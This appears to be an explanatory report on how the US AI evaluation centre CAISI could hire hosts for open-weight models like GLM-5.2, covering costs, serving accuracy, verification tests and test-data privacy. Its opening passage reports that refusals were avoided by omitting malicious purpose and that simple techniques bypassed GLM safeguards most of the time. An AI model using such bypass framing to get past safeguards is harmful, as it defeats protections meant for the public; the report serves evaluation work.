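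The wording of a request can strongly affect whether even an unmodified model refuses it, so an attacker could avoid some refusals by leaving out the malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build working exploits and didn't mention a malicious purpose.

The comparison with US models also needs some care. CAISI tested closed models with all the safeguards that ordinary users encounter, including any separate filters the developer had set up. It tested open-weight models without added filters, which is realistic when users run the models themselves. However, a company that offers GLM-5.2 as a service could add its own filters and get better results.

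Fasano and colleagues also found weak safeguards in GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with CAISI's finding that neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to help develop exploits.

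Refusals can also lower a capability score. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the closed US models without the developers' additional filters, but it did not remove the refusals trained into the models, open or closed. These refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, because the model did not refuse in the tasks CAISI checked. In biology, CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Its results therefore do not show how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon, with or without its safeguards.

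## Getting large new models running quickly

NIST wanted a host that could support new models "within the first few business days after they become available". To run a new model, the host needs the model's weights, enough GPU memory to hold them, and software that supports its architecture. CAISI then needs to send the model a very large number of requests over a short period to evaluate it.

### Fitting the weights into memory

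GLM-5.2's files contain 753,329,940,480 weights, according to *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The model uses only a small share of these weights for each token. Most of its layers have 256 blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses eight of these per token, plus one that it always uses. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

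A server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, or 141 GB per GPU. GLM-5.2 fits on one server at one byte per weight, where it takes up about 753 GB. The original files use two bytes per weight, so that version takes up about 1,507 GB and needs two servers working together. CAISI ran a one-byte version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users.

The memory left over limits how many conversations the server can handle at once. Inference software stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them. Based on the design SemiAnalysis describes, GLM-5.2 should need to store 576 numbers per token in each of its 78 layers, or about 90 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. The 375 GB left on the H200 server could hold about four million tokens at best. That is enough for 40 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, or four at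 the model's maximum length of about a million tokens.

The same calculation for Kimi K3 would require the number of weights and the bits per weight, but UK AISI / CAISI give neither in their assessment. The number of bits can matter as much as the number of weights. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking to run with four-bit weights, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025). A trillion weights at four bits each take up about 500 GB, a third less than GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight.

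### Why a new design needs new software

Hosts commonly run models with open-source programs such as vLLM and SGLang. These programs must perform each model's computations correctly and in the right order, so hosts may have to change their software when a developer changes its model's design.

GLM-5.2 has a new version of attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. To reduce computation, a component called an indexer picks out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and attention uses only those. But the indexer still has to score every earlier token, which is slow in a long conversation, so Z.ai runs it in only one of every four layers and reuses its selection in the other three. Z.ai says this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 when the conversation is a million tokens long.

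Software written for models with an indexer in every layer would not run this design correctly. SemiAnalysis lists the oldest versions that support it, including vLLM 0.23.0 and SGLang 0.5.13.post1. A host with older software has to upgrade and should then check that its other models still work.

GLM-5.3 should have been much easier to host. According to Z.ai's model description, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its later training. A host that already served GLM-5.2 could keep its hardware and most of its setup, replace the weights and update a few settings. For example, GLM-5.3 always reasons before it answers, while users could turn this off in GLM-5.2. NIST set the same target of a few business days for all new models, which would be generous for one like GLM-5.3 and could be tight for one with a new design.

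### What an evaluation uses

CAISI limits how much text a model may read and write in each task. For several benchmarks it sets the limit in weighted tokens, which count some kinds of text more heavily than others:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so input needs two terms. Unique input includes each piece of text once, and total input includes it every time the agent sends it.

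Suppose an agent takes 50 steps. At each step, the model writes 1,000 tokens and a software tool returns 1,000 more. The model writes 50,000 tokens in all and receives 50,000 from the tool. The agent resends the conversation at every step, and the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens each time, so the total input is 2.45 million tokens. If only the tool's results count as unique input, the task uses about 110,000 weighted tokens: 50,000 for output, 11,500 for unique input and 49,000 for total input.

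CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI's set of hacking challenges, has 285 tasks with a limit of one million weighted tokens each, or 285 million in total. CAISI gives DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro as $3.48 per million output tokens, so the whole set would cost about $990 if the model reached the limit on every task using only output tokens.

That is a rough estimate, not a maximum. At DeepSeek's prices, new input costs $1.74 per million tokens, half as much as output, but uses only a quarter as much of the budget. A run of only new input would cost about $1,980, although no real agent would work that way. CAISI's actual costs for V4 Pro were different because it ran only some of the challenges and served the model on cloud GPUs instead of paying DeepSeek by the token.

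Other tests have similar costs. SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 489 software problems with a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens each, would cost about $850, again assuming that all tokens are output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* reports that running the model through the firm's nine benchmarks took 170 million output tokens and cost $1,238.50. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* reports that Artificial Analysis' tests of Kimi K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens and cost $356.

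Some security tests need far more text. In the simulated attack on a company network, the US and British institutes allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens per attempt and ran ten attempts, or up to a billion tokens in total. Much of that was probably earlier text that the agent sent again. Even so, a large evaluation's token bill is likely to be thousands of dollars rather than millions.

### Many requests at once

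Speed is a bigger problem than cost. Z.ai's description of GLM-5.3 gives typical speeds of 115 tokens per second for that model and 40 for Kimi K3. At those rates, a million output tokens take 2.4 hours with GLM-5.3 and almost seven with Kimi K3. Running 285 tasks of that length one after another would take CAISI 29 days with GLM-5.3 and 82 with Kimi K3.

CAISI can avoid this by running many tasks at the same time. Doing so requires high concurrency (requests at one time) and high throughput (tokens in and out), both of which NIST added to the notice in March. If GLM-5.3 ran all 285 tasks at once without slowing down on any of them, it would finish in 2.4 hours and generate about 33,000 tokens per second. But requests that share a server slow one another down, so a host can advertise high throughput while each task runs slowly.

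Memory also limits how many conversations can run at once. If each of the 285 conversations grew to 100,000 tokens, they would need room for 28.5 million tokens, which would take about seven H200 servers by the estimate above. CAISI would need all seven for a few hours or days, then perhaps none until the next important model came out.

CAISI's demand for open-weight models comes in bursts. It published two evaluations within a week in July 2026 and the next one in September. A host's other customers also want to try a new model in its first days, so the host may have little spare capacity when CAISI needs it most.

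### Three ways to pay for capacity

Hosts sell inference in several forms, which suit these bursts to different degrees:

| Service | How it works | Usual payment | Main drawback for CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service | Many customers use the same running copies of a model | Per token | The host chooses the models and may limit each customer's requests |
| Dedicated deployment | The host runs a copy for one customer | For the time the GPUs run | CAISI pays for idle time until it shuts the copy down |
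| Reserved capacity | The host sets GPUs aside for an agreed period | For the whole period | CAISI pays between evaluations too |

NIST's wording favors a shared service for most work. The host had to scale up quickly "without requiring that CAISI reserve all needed inference capacity in advance". Because of the word "all", CAISI could still reserve a small amount and use the shared service for the rest.

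However, a shared service alone would not meet the requirement on choice of models. NIST asked for a large selection by default and for other open-weight models "on-demand". A host has little reason to keep an unpopular model running for everyone, so it would probably offer that model as a dedicated deployment.

CAISI could have good reasons to ask for unpopular models. It compares new models with older ones, which hosts may drop as demand falls, and it may also want modified versions. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 lists 37 quantized versions and three that other developers have trained further. CAISI could not use a host that served only the official release to test any of these, or a version with the safeguards removed.

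A service with 99% uptime can be down for more than seven hours in a 30-day month, while one with 99.9% uptime can be down for about 43 minutes. CAISI can repeat a failed request more easily than a company with customers waiting, but an outage could still ruin an agent task that has been running for hours. A monthly average could also hide repeated failures in the first few days after a model's release, when CAISI would be using the service most.

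### What "typical industry pricing" leaves out

The prices developers charge on their own servers give some idea of the going rate. Artificial Analysis lists GLM-5.3 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, which is about a fifth less than V4 Pro for input and about a quarter more for output.

These prices are a poor guide to what an agent would cost because they leave out the discount for repeated input. Hosts often cache the earlier part of a conversation, meaning they store the results of processing it, and charge less when the customer sends that part again. DeepSeek's discount is over 99%, and GLM-5.3's is 81%. The 50-step task described above would cost about 30 cents with V4 Pro and 93 cents with GLM-5.3. Without the discount, even V4 Pro would cost about $4.40.

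Two hosts with nearly the same list prices could therefore charge CAISI very different amounts. NIST would learn more by asking companies to price a sample evaluation than by comparing their rates per token. For dedicated deployments, it would also need to know the hourly price and how long the host takes to start and stop a model.

### From release to publication

Hosts do not always have a new model ready within a few business days. NVIDIA gives 8 December 2025 as the date Kimi K2 Thinking became available on its site for trying out models, 32 days after Moonshot released it. CAISI had evaluated the model by then and published the results four days later. One late listing is weak evidence about the market as a whole, but it shows that a large company with plenty of GPUs may not offer a new model quickly.

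CAISI itself has usually taken about a month to publish:

| Model | Model released | Weights released | CAISI published | Days from model release | Days from weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Same day | 12 December 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | – | 1 May 2026 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Same day | 17 July 2026 | 31 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Planned by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Published before the planned date |
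| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 | 23 |

CAISI's report on V4 Pro dates the evaluation to April but does not give the model's release date. The date for GLM-5.3's weights comes from an article, also called *GLM-5.3*, on the Italian site noze. It notes that the weights arrived three days earlier than Z.ai had announced.

Hosting can explain only part of these delays. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, after 22 days, and NIST published it nine days later. A faster host could not have shortened those nine days. The 22 days also included testing, analysis and a check that CAISI could reproduce some of Z.ai's own scores. CAISI has not said how many of those days it spent getting the model to run.

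Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for the first 11 days while it worked on safety controls. CAISI then took another 23 days, even though the model had the same design as one CAISI had already run. Setting up the software seems unlikely to have taken most of that time.

### Kimi K3's hosting problem

CAISI published fastest on Kimi K3, but it tested that model less. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so CAISI could not download the model and run it on cloud servers as it had with GLM-5.2. In their joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI say they ran only "a selective set of cyber evaluations" because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

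They do not say who ran the servers or what the difficulty was. Request limits or slow responses could have ruled out some tests. The institutes may also have been unwilling to send private test questions to somebody else's servers.

The assessment left out biology and agent hijacking. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from only the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. They warned that this estimate was therefore less certain than those for other models, which drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

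The service NIST was looking for would probably not have solved this problem in the first week. Other hosts could not serve Kimi K3 then either, unless Moonshot gave them early access to the weights.

A commercial host would have been more useful once the weights were out. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom license. A host might need time to check such a license before offering the model to customers, whereas GLM-5.2 came with the standard, very permissive MIT license. CAISI could then have run the tests it had left out, but NIST's page on Kimi K3, last updated on 12 August, still describes the results as preliminary. NIST's news list shows no fuller report since.

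Kimi K3 also shows an ambiguity in NIST's wording. A model can "become available" through its developer's API well before anyone can download the weights, and for Kimi K3 the two planned dates were up to 11 days apart. A contract would have to specify which date the deadline is counted from. If it were the API release, a host could miss the deadline before the weights were released.

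## Checking that a host runs a model correctly

NIST asked for a service "configured for accurate inference" and specified that reasoning and tool calling had to work. "Accurate" here means that the host runs the model correctly, whether or not the model's answers are right. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong on its developer's own servers should also get it wrong on an accurate host. Most hosting faults make a model look weaker than it is, so an evaluation on a faulty host would understate what an attacker could do with the same weights.

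NIST did not say whether the host's output has to match that of the published weights, run exactly as released, or that of the developer's paid service. The two sometimes differ. A workable definition is that a host is accurate if every possible answer is about as likely as it would be from a trusted copy of the model running with the developer's formatting and settings. The definition needs probabilities because the software normally picks tokens at random, so even a perfect host rarely gives the same long answer twice.

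### Where hosts go wrong

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The paper warns that hosts may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities". Several of the causes it names produce no error message.

Quantization saves memory by rounding the weights. Suppose the weights in one block run from −0.8 to 0.7. Four bits can represent 16 values, so a simple scheme spaces them 0.1 apart and stores a weight of 0.234 as 0.2. Eight bits can represent 256 values, and the same weight becomes about 0.235. The errors are small, but they pass through dozens of layers and can change which token the software picks. A host can also round the intermediate results it keeps for each conversation, so the number of bits per weight does not fully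 describe what it has rounded. For example, the vLLM project's recipe for *GLM-5.3* stores these results in eight bits.

Eight-bit versions usually lose little accuracy. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran over 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models and found that one 8-bit format was effectively lossless, while another reduced accuracy by 1–3%. A low number of bits is not a sign of tampering. Like Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K3 runs with four-bit weights, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi K3*.

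A chat template puts a conversation into the fixed format used in the model's training, with markers showing who is speaking and where each turn ends. If the host leaves out a marker or puts the list of tools in the wrong place, the model receives text unlike its training data. It will usually still answer, but it may ignore instructions or go on to write the user's next message.

Tool calls need a translation in the other direction, from the model's text to a request that the agent's software can carry out. The model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in a particular format, and a program called a parser finds this text and converts it. If the parser is written for a different format, the request stays in the answer as ordinary text, and the software may act as if the model has finished. The vLLM recipe for GLM-5.3 uses a parser called glm47 for tool calls and another called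 glm45 for reasoning, so a host can't choose a parser just by matching the model's name.

The reasoning parser separates the model's reasoning from its final answer. If the parser fails, the answer may end up in the wrong field, and an automatic grader will receive an empty response. A host can also lose the reasoning between steps, leaving an agent that has spent 20 steps testing a theory with a record of its actions but no reasons for them. By default, *GLM-5.3* keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation, but Z.ai recommends clearing it for ordinary chat. A host that applied the chat setting to all requests would make agents perform worse.

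Length limits cause similar problems. In its GLM-5.3 benchmarks, Z.ai allowed between 300,000 and a million tokens of context, the text the model can take into account at once. A host with a limit of 200,000 would have to stop some long tasks early or drop the oldest messages, which may include the instructions. Z.ai also let the model write up to 163,840 tokens on one test of expert knowledge. A host that stopped it at 32,000 could cut it off before it reached an answer.

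Hosts may also change the settings that control how the software picks each token. The main one, temperature, sets how random the choice is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%. Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. At a top-p of 0.95, the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together account for 95% of the probability.

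No single combination of settings is right for every test. Z.ai used a temperature of 0.95 on one software benchmark and 1.0 on most others. For Kimi K3, NVIDIA gives a top-p of 0.95 for single-step tasks and 1.0 for agents. The host therefore has to pass whatever settings CAISI chooses to the model. Even when the software works correctly, a tester can get a different setting from the one requested. GLM-5.3 accepts three levels of reasoning effort, "low", "high" and "max", and treats anything else as "max", including a request for "medium".

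The last source of variation is batching, in which a server processes several customers' requests together. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Batch size can change how GPUs divide their sums, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

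Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, they sent a Qwen3 model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When they rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. This variation need not make a model worse, but it means CAISI cannot test an ordinary host by checking for identical text.

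### How small faults add up

A fault that affects 2% of tool calls would barely matter in a conversation with one call. In a task with 50 calls, the chance that none of them fails is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The table gives the share of runs without a failure at different rates, assuming that failures are independent:

| Calls that fail | Runs of 50 calls with no failure | Runs of 300 calls with no failure |
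|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 22% |
| 2% | 36% | 0.2% |

CAISI allows 300 messages per task on ExploitBench, so the last column is relevant to its work, although not every message has to contain a tool call.

A failed call does not always ruin a run, because an agent that sees an error message and tries again may lose only a little time. At the 2% failure rate, an agent that recovered from nine in ten failures would still get through about 90% of 50-call runs. But it can't recover from a failure it doesn't notice, such as when the parser leaves a request in the text and the run then ends.

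Failures also tend to cluster. A parser might fail only on calls that contain a particular kind of quotation mark. More runs would then be free of failures than the table suggests, but any task that needed such a call would fail every time. From the score alone, CAISI would probably conclude that the model couldn't do those tasks.

### Differences that testers have measured

Moonshot published a test called the K2 Vendor Verifier in 2025, after users reported that its Kimi K2 model handled tools badly at some other hosts. The test sends the same requests to each host and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. In an early round of 2,000 requests per host, Moonshot's service made 522 tool calls, all in the required format. One outside host made only 94, and another made 553, of which 46 (about 8%) had the wrong format.

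The host with 94 calls had the more serious problem, yet only four of those calls had the wrong format. A check of formatting alone would have ranked it above the host with 553 calls. A useful test must therefore also check whether the model calls a tool when it should. According to AI Beat, Moonshot later released a test suite for hosts on the same day as a new model, Kimi K2.6. That would let hosts check their setup from the start.

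In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at about a dozen hosts and found large differences in math scores. Simon Willison described the results in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025). Each host's version took a high school math contest 32 times. Several hosts scored 93.3%, Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft scored 80.0%, and a host that sold a compressed version of the model scored 36.7%.

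Microsoft traced its low score to an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for reasoning effort. Testers had asked for high effort and received medium. Microsoft soon fixed the problem, so the figures are weak evidence of how its service performs today. The problem arose less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss. This timing matters for CAISI because NIST wants new models within a few business days, when hosts have had the least time to find such mistakes.

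### Detecting a changed model from its answers

Benchmarks are a slow way to find out that a host has altered a model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a more direct test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and checks whether the two sets could have come from the same source.

The best of their tests used a simple measure of similarity *k*, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. If *x* and *x′* are two answers from the trusted copy and *y* and *y′* are two from the host, the test estimates

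*D* = average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

*D* is close to zero if the host runs the same model, because its answers then resemble the trusted copy's as much as the answers within each set resemble one another. If the host has changed the model, answers from different sets are less alike, which raises *D*. The tester then calculates how often chance alone would produce a value that high.

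With an average of ten answers per prompt, this test had a median detection rate of 77% across many kinds of alteration. When the researchers tried it on commercial hosts of four Llama models, the output differed detectably from that of Meta's released weights in 11 of 31 cases. A detected difference is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the model is worse, because a harmless change can also alter the wording of answers.

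In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later studied hosts that try to avoid detection. They found that tests based only on text had trouble detecting subtle changes such as quantization, and hosts that sent only some requests to a cheaper model. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to tokens worked better, but many hosts don't reveal them.

*DiFR*, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), requires the host to use the same random seed as the tester, the number that determines the software's random choices. The tester can then predict nearly every token an honest host should produce, despite small numerical differences. This method distinguished a four-bit version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. NIST could require by contract that the host let CAISI set the seed, whereas an ordinary customer is limited to the options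 the API offers.

All these methods need a trusted copy of the model. CAISI could run one briefly on rented GPUs to generate the reference answers, then shut it down.

### What CAISI checks now

For its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the weights on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API or any other host's. It warned that those services might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. However, evaluators who host models themselves can also make mistakes, and the International Network considers degraded models a particular risk for them.

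CAISI chose the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 to match Z.ai's own service, relying on a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to hosts. This is reasonable for measuring what most users get, but someone with enough hardware could run the 16-bit version, which might be slightly more capable. The choice may matter less for GLM-5.3, because the main download in vLLM's recipe is the 8-bit version and the 16-bit weights are in a separate collection.

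For everything else, CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommended, including temperature, context length and preserving earlier reasoning. It then reproduced the scores Z.ai had published on two tests, GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME math contest, to rule out setup errors and to confirm that the 8-bit version was not significantly worse. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI also used the developer's settings but reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score. The joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 mentions no such check.

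The math tests show how much a score can depend on the prompt. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without Z.ai's recommended prompt, which is only a request for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. The prompt contains no mathematical help, so it may have improved the model's reasoning or only made its answers easier to grade. Either way, the effect was larger than the differences between the five models in CAISI's table, whose best and worst scores were less than four points apart on each of the three math benchmarks.

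This makes a developer's score harder to use as a check. If CAISI gets a lower score, the cause may be the host, the prompt or the grading. If it gets the same score, a better prompt may have made up for a worse host. CAISI can only separate these effects by changing one thing at a time.

### How much a matching score proves

GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 90% on 198 questions, that is 2.1 percentage points. CAISI reports a score of 91.4% for GLM-5.2 with an error of 2.0 points, which gives a 95% range of about 87.5% to 95.3%. CAISI could easily miss a host that lowered the model's score by two points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 88%, it would need about 3,800 questions for the host and another 3,800 for the reference.

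CAISI can do much better by giving both versions the same questions. Much of the standard error reflects which questions happen to be on the test, and that part cancels out. Suppose a model always gets 80% of the questions right, always gets 5% wrong and gets the other 15% right two times out of three. Its average score is 90%, and chance moves the score of a single run by about 1.3 points. With one run on each version, CAISI would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about five points. With 16 runs on each, it would have the same chance of detecting a loss of about 1.3 points.

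CAISI has not said how many runs it used for these checks or how close its scores had to be to the developer's. In AI 800-3, a report on benchmark statistics, NIST applied a more elaborate statistical model to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The larger gap in CAISI's check is that a multiple-choice science test and a math contest don't normally involve tools or long conversations, so a faulty tool parser would leave both scores unchanged. More runs would not fix this. CAISI's main results on hacking and software come from agents that call tools many times. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which agents repair software. That score makes a complete breakdown very unlikely, but a fault in 2% of calls could still be present. Comparing agent scores with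 the developer's would be less conclusive, since CAISI's scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'. CAISI attributes this to differences in prompts, agent software and token limits.

The check catches serious mistakes, such as ignored reasoning settings or a badly broken template, and requires few resources. A reproduced score is good evidence that the host has no serious problems handling ordinary questions and answers.

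### A checklist NIST could have written

NIST required the host to have "a validation checklist in place to test that models are served correctly". It did not say what should be on the checklist or whether CAISI would see the results.

On 30 January 2026, less than a month before the hosting notice, NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing goals and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The hosting notice does not mention these practices.

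The January draft seems to be the latest version. NIST took comments on it until 31 March, and the International Network was still linking to it in July. NIST's list of the center's publications includes no final version, but it also omits the draft, so this is weak evidence.

In one of the comments, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy was "necessary but insufficient" as a goal and that evaluators should also measure reliability. This is relevant to hosting because two hosts could have the same average score even if one of them failed unpredictably, and an agent on that host would be more likely to fail during a long task.

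The International Network's guidance builds on AI 800-2 and deals with hosting more directly. It tells evaluators to record which host they used and any known details of its setup, and to investigate large differences from published scores. However, it suggests making this comparison on an "exploratory" set of questions, which the document elsewhere describes as having only two to five questions. If a faulty host reduced a model's accuracy from 90% to 70%, the model would still answer at least four of five questions correctly more than half the time.

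The checklist below is an illustration, not a NIST document. The pass marks are examples based on the calculations above.

| Check | Method | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and software | Compare the files with the developer's release; record the software version and the bits used for weights and stored results | Identical files, or a documented reason for any change |
| Chat template | Format 100 conversations, some with tools, and compare them with the developer's template | Every token matches |
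| Tool call format | Make 1,500 calls with varied inputs, including long text and unusual characters | No failures |
| Choice to use a tool | Send the same 2,000 requests to the host and a trusted copy | Similar numbers of calls, on mostly the same requests |
| Reasoning | Inspect conversations of many steps at each effort level | Earlier reasoning is present when requested, and effort settings take effect |
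| Length | Place a fact near the start of requests of up to 95% of the maximum length | The host accepts every request, and the model finds the fact about as often as the trusted copy does |
| Sampling | Generate one token 1,000 times at two temperatures | Frequencies match the trusted copy's, within chance |
| Overall output | Compare answers with the trusted copy's, using a model equality test | No significant difference, or an explanation for it |
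| Benchmark score | Run GPQA-Diamond 16 times on the host and 16 times on the trusted copy | Average scores within 1.3 points |

The figure of 1,500 tool calls comes from a statistical rule of thumb. After *n* attempts without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*, which is 0.2% for 1,500 calls. At that rate, about 90% of 50-call runs would have no failures. For the same share of 300-call runs to have no failures, the rate would have to be about 0.035%, and CAISI would need more than 8,500 calls without a failure to confirm it.

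These checks are inexpensive. Sixteen runs of GPQA-Diamond produce 3,168 answers, and if each took 20,000 tokens, the host's share would cost about $280 at GLM-5.3's output price. Preparing the trusted copy would take more work, particularly for a model with a new design. The host could check files, templates and tool calls on the first day and run the other checks once CAISI had its reference answers.

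A host would have to repeat the short checks whenever it updated its software, since an update for one model can break another. CAISI should also run some checks itself without announcing them. A host that knew which questions were on the checklist could treat them differently, or fix only the faults those questions revealed and miss others. Unpublished questions would make a better test, but CAISI would have to send them to the host to run the check.

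## Keeping test data private and secure

The full text of NIST's privacy rule was "Not retain inference data". It appeared in both versions of the notice, but NIST did not define "inference data" in either. The term includes at least the text CAISI sends to a model and everything the model writes back, including its reasoning and tool calls. In a broader sense, it also includes records about each request, such as its length and when CAISI sent it.

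The rule would matter more if CAISI hired a host. CAISI has run open-weight models on its own cloud servers, so no hosting company received its questions through an API. But it already sends its private tests to outside services when it evaluates OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud-based APIs. It has not published the terms under which those services handle its data.

### Four different promises

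Hosts make several promises about customers' data that sound alike but allow different things:

| What the host promises | What it could still do |
|---|---|
| Not to train models on the data | Store the data and let staff read it |
| Not to let staff read the data | Store the data and scan it automatically |
| Not to store the data | Let staff read requests as they arrive |
| To be unable to read the data | Store an encrypted copy |

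NIST asked only that the host not store the data. In practice, this also prevents the host from training on the data later, because it no longer has the text.

The French company Mistral makes separate promises about training and storage. According to its *Zero data retention*, customers can opt out of training without any change to storage, but they must apply for zero storage and may be refused. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) offers eligible customers a combined promise of no storage, no staff access and no training unless the customer agrees.

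OpenAI is also developing an option in which it would store encrypted conversations but only the customer would hold the keys. Automated systems would check for misuse and tell OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of a problem. NIST's rule would forbid a host from working this way, even though its staff could not read the stored data, but would allow a host to let engineers watch live requests as long as it stored none of them. Some newer GPUs have a mode that would prevent such watching by blocking the server's operator from reading memory in use, but NIST did not ask for it.

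### What stored requests could reveal

A leak from a host could expose, for example, parts of PortBench, the unpublished programming test that CAISI built. The host would see the original program and the model's translation of it into another programming language. It would not need to see the hidden test cases used for scoring, which CAISI can run on its own machines.

If the tasks and some good answers reached a later model's training data, that model could do well from memory. If a third of the tasks leaked, and a model that would otherwise score 42% got 95% on those, its overall score would be about 60%, close to what Opus 4.8 achieved without a leak. CAISI would then have to write new tasks and test older models on them to make a fair comparison.

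The problems in SWE-bench Verified are public, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training and that this made them more likely to succeed. CAISI still uses the test alongside PortBench. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about six points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. Leaked problems may explain part of the difference between those gaps, but the two tests also require different skills.

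A test can also be partly private. CAISI counts the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI-2 as uncontaminated, while noting that a few outside parties may have seen its tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a programming benchmark, has a public set of problems and a held-out set that its creators use to check for overfitting. A model that does much better on the public set may have trained on it. CAISI could do the same by withholding some PortBench tasks from any hired host.

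Leaks from CAISI's other private tests could do more direct harm. Its automated system for hijacking agents produces attacks that may work on models people already use. A developer that obtained the 30 malicious cyber requests could train its next model to refuse those and little else. The biology test contains sensitive questions, and a host's logs would contain both the questions and the models' answers. Anyone who obtained the logs could also learn which models and dangers the government was studying before it published anything.

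Stored exploits from ExploitBench are a smaller concern, because they would mainly threaten people who had not installed the existing patches.

### Abuse logs, caches, crash reports and bills

Many hosts scan requests for misuse and keep the suspicious ones. CAISI's requests would often look suspicious because many ask for help with attacks. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, keeps flagged requests and answers for OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Test data may therefore be easier to keep private with the open-weight models NIST wanted hosted. Amazon may also suspend customers who don't respond to questions about possible violations, so CAISI would need to agree on its testing with a host in advance.

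Caches are harder to judge because running an agent without them can cost many times more. Fireworks' *Zero Data Retention* says that the company, which hosts open models, may keep cached prompts in memory for several minutes. Google keeps caches for its own Gemini models for up to 24 hours and may store some of them encrypted on disk, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

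Google's disk caches hold numbers computed from the text rather than the text itself. For an open-weight model, this offers little protection without encryption, because anyone with the weights could, in principle, recover the text by checking which tokens produce those numbers. A sensible contract would allow short-lived caches in memory and forbid caches on disk.

When software crashes, it may save a copy of its memory for engineers to study, and that copy can contain customers' requests. Fireworks says it does not write prompts or answers to permanent storage, which should rule out such copies, but it does not mention crash reports. Google keeps some data for debugging. If a model uses Google Search, Google stores the search queries for up to three days, and if it uses Google Maps, Google stores prompts and answers for 30 days. Customers can't turn off this storage while using those features.

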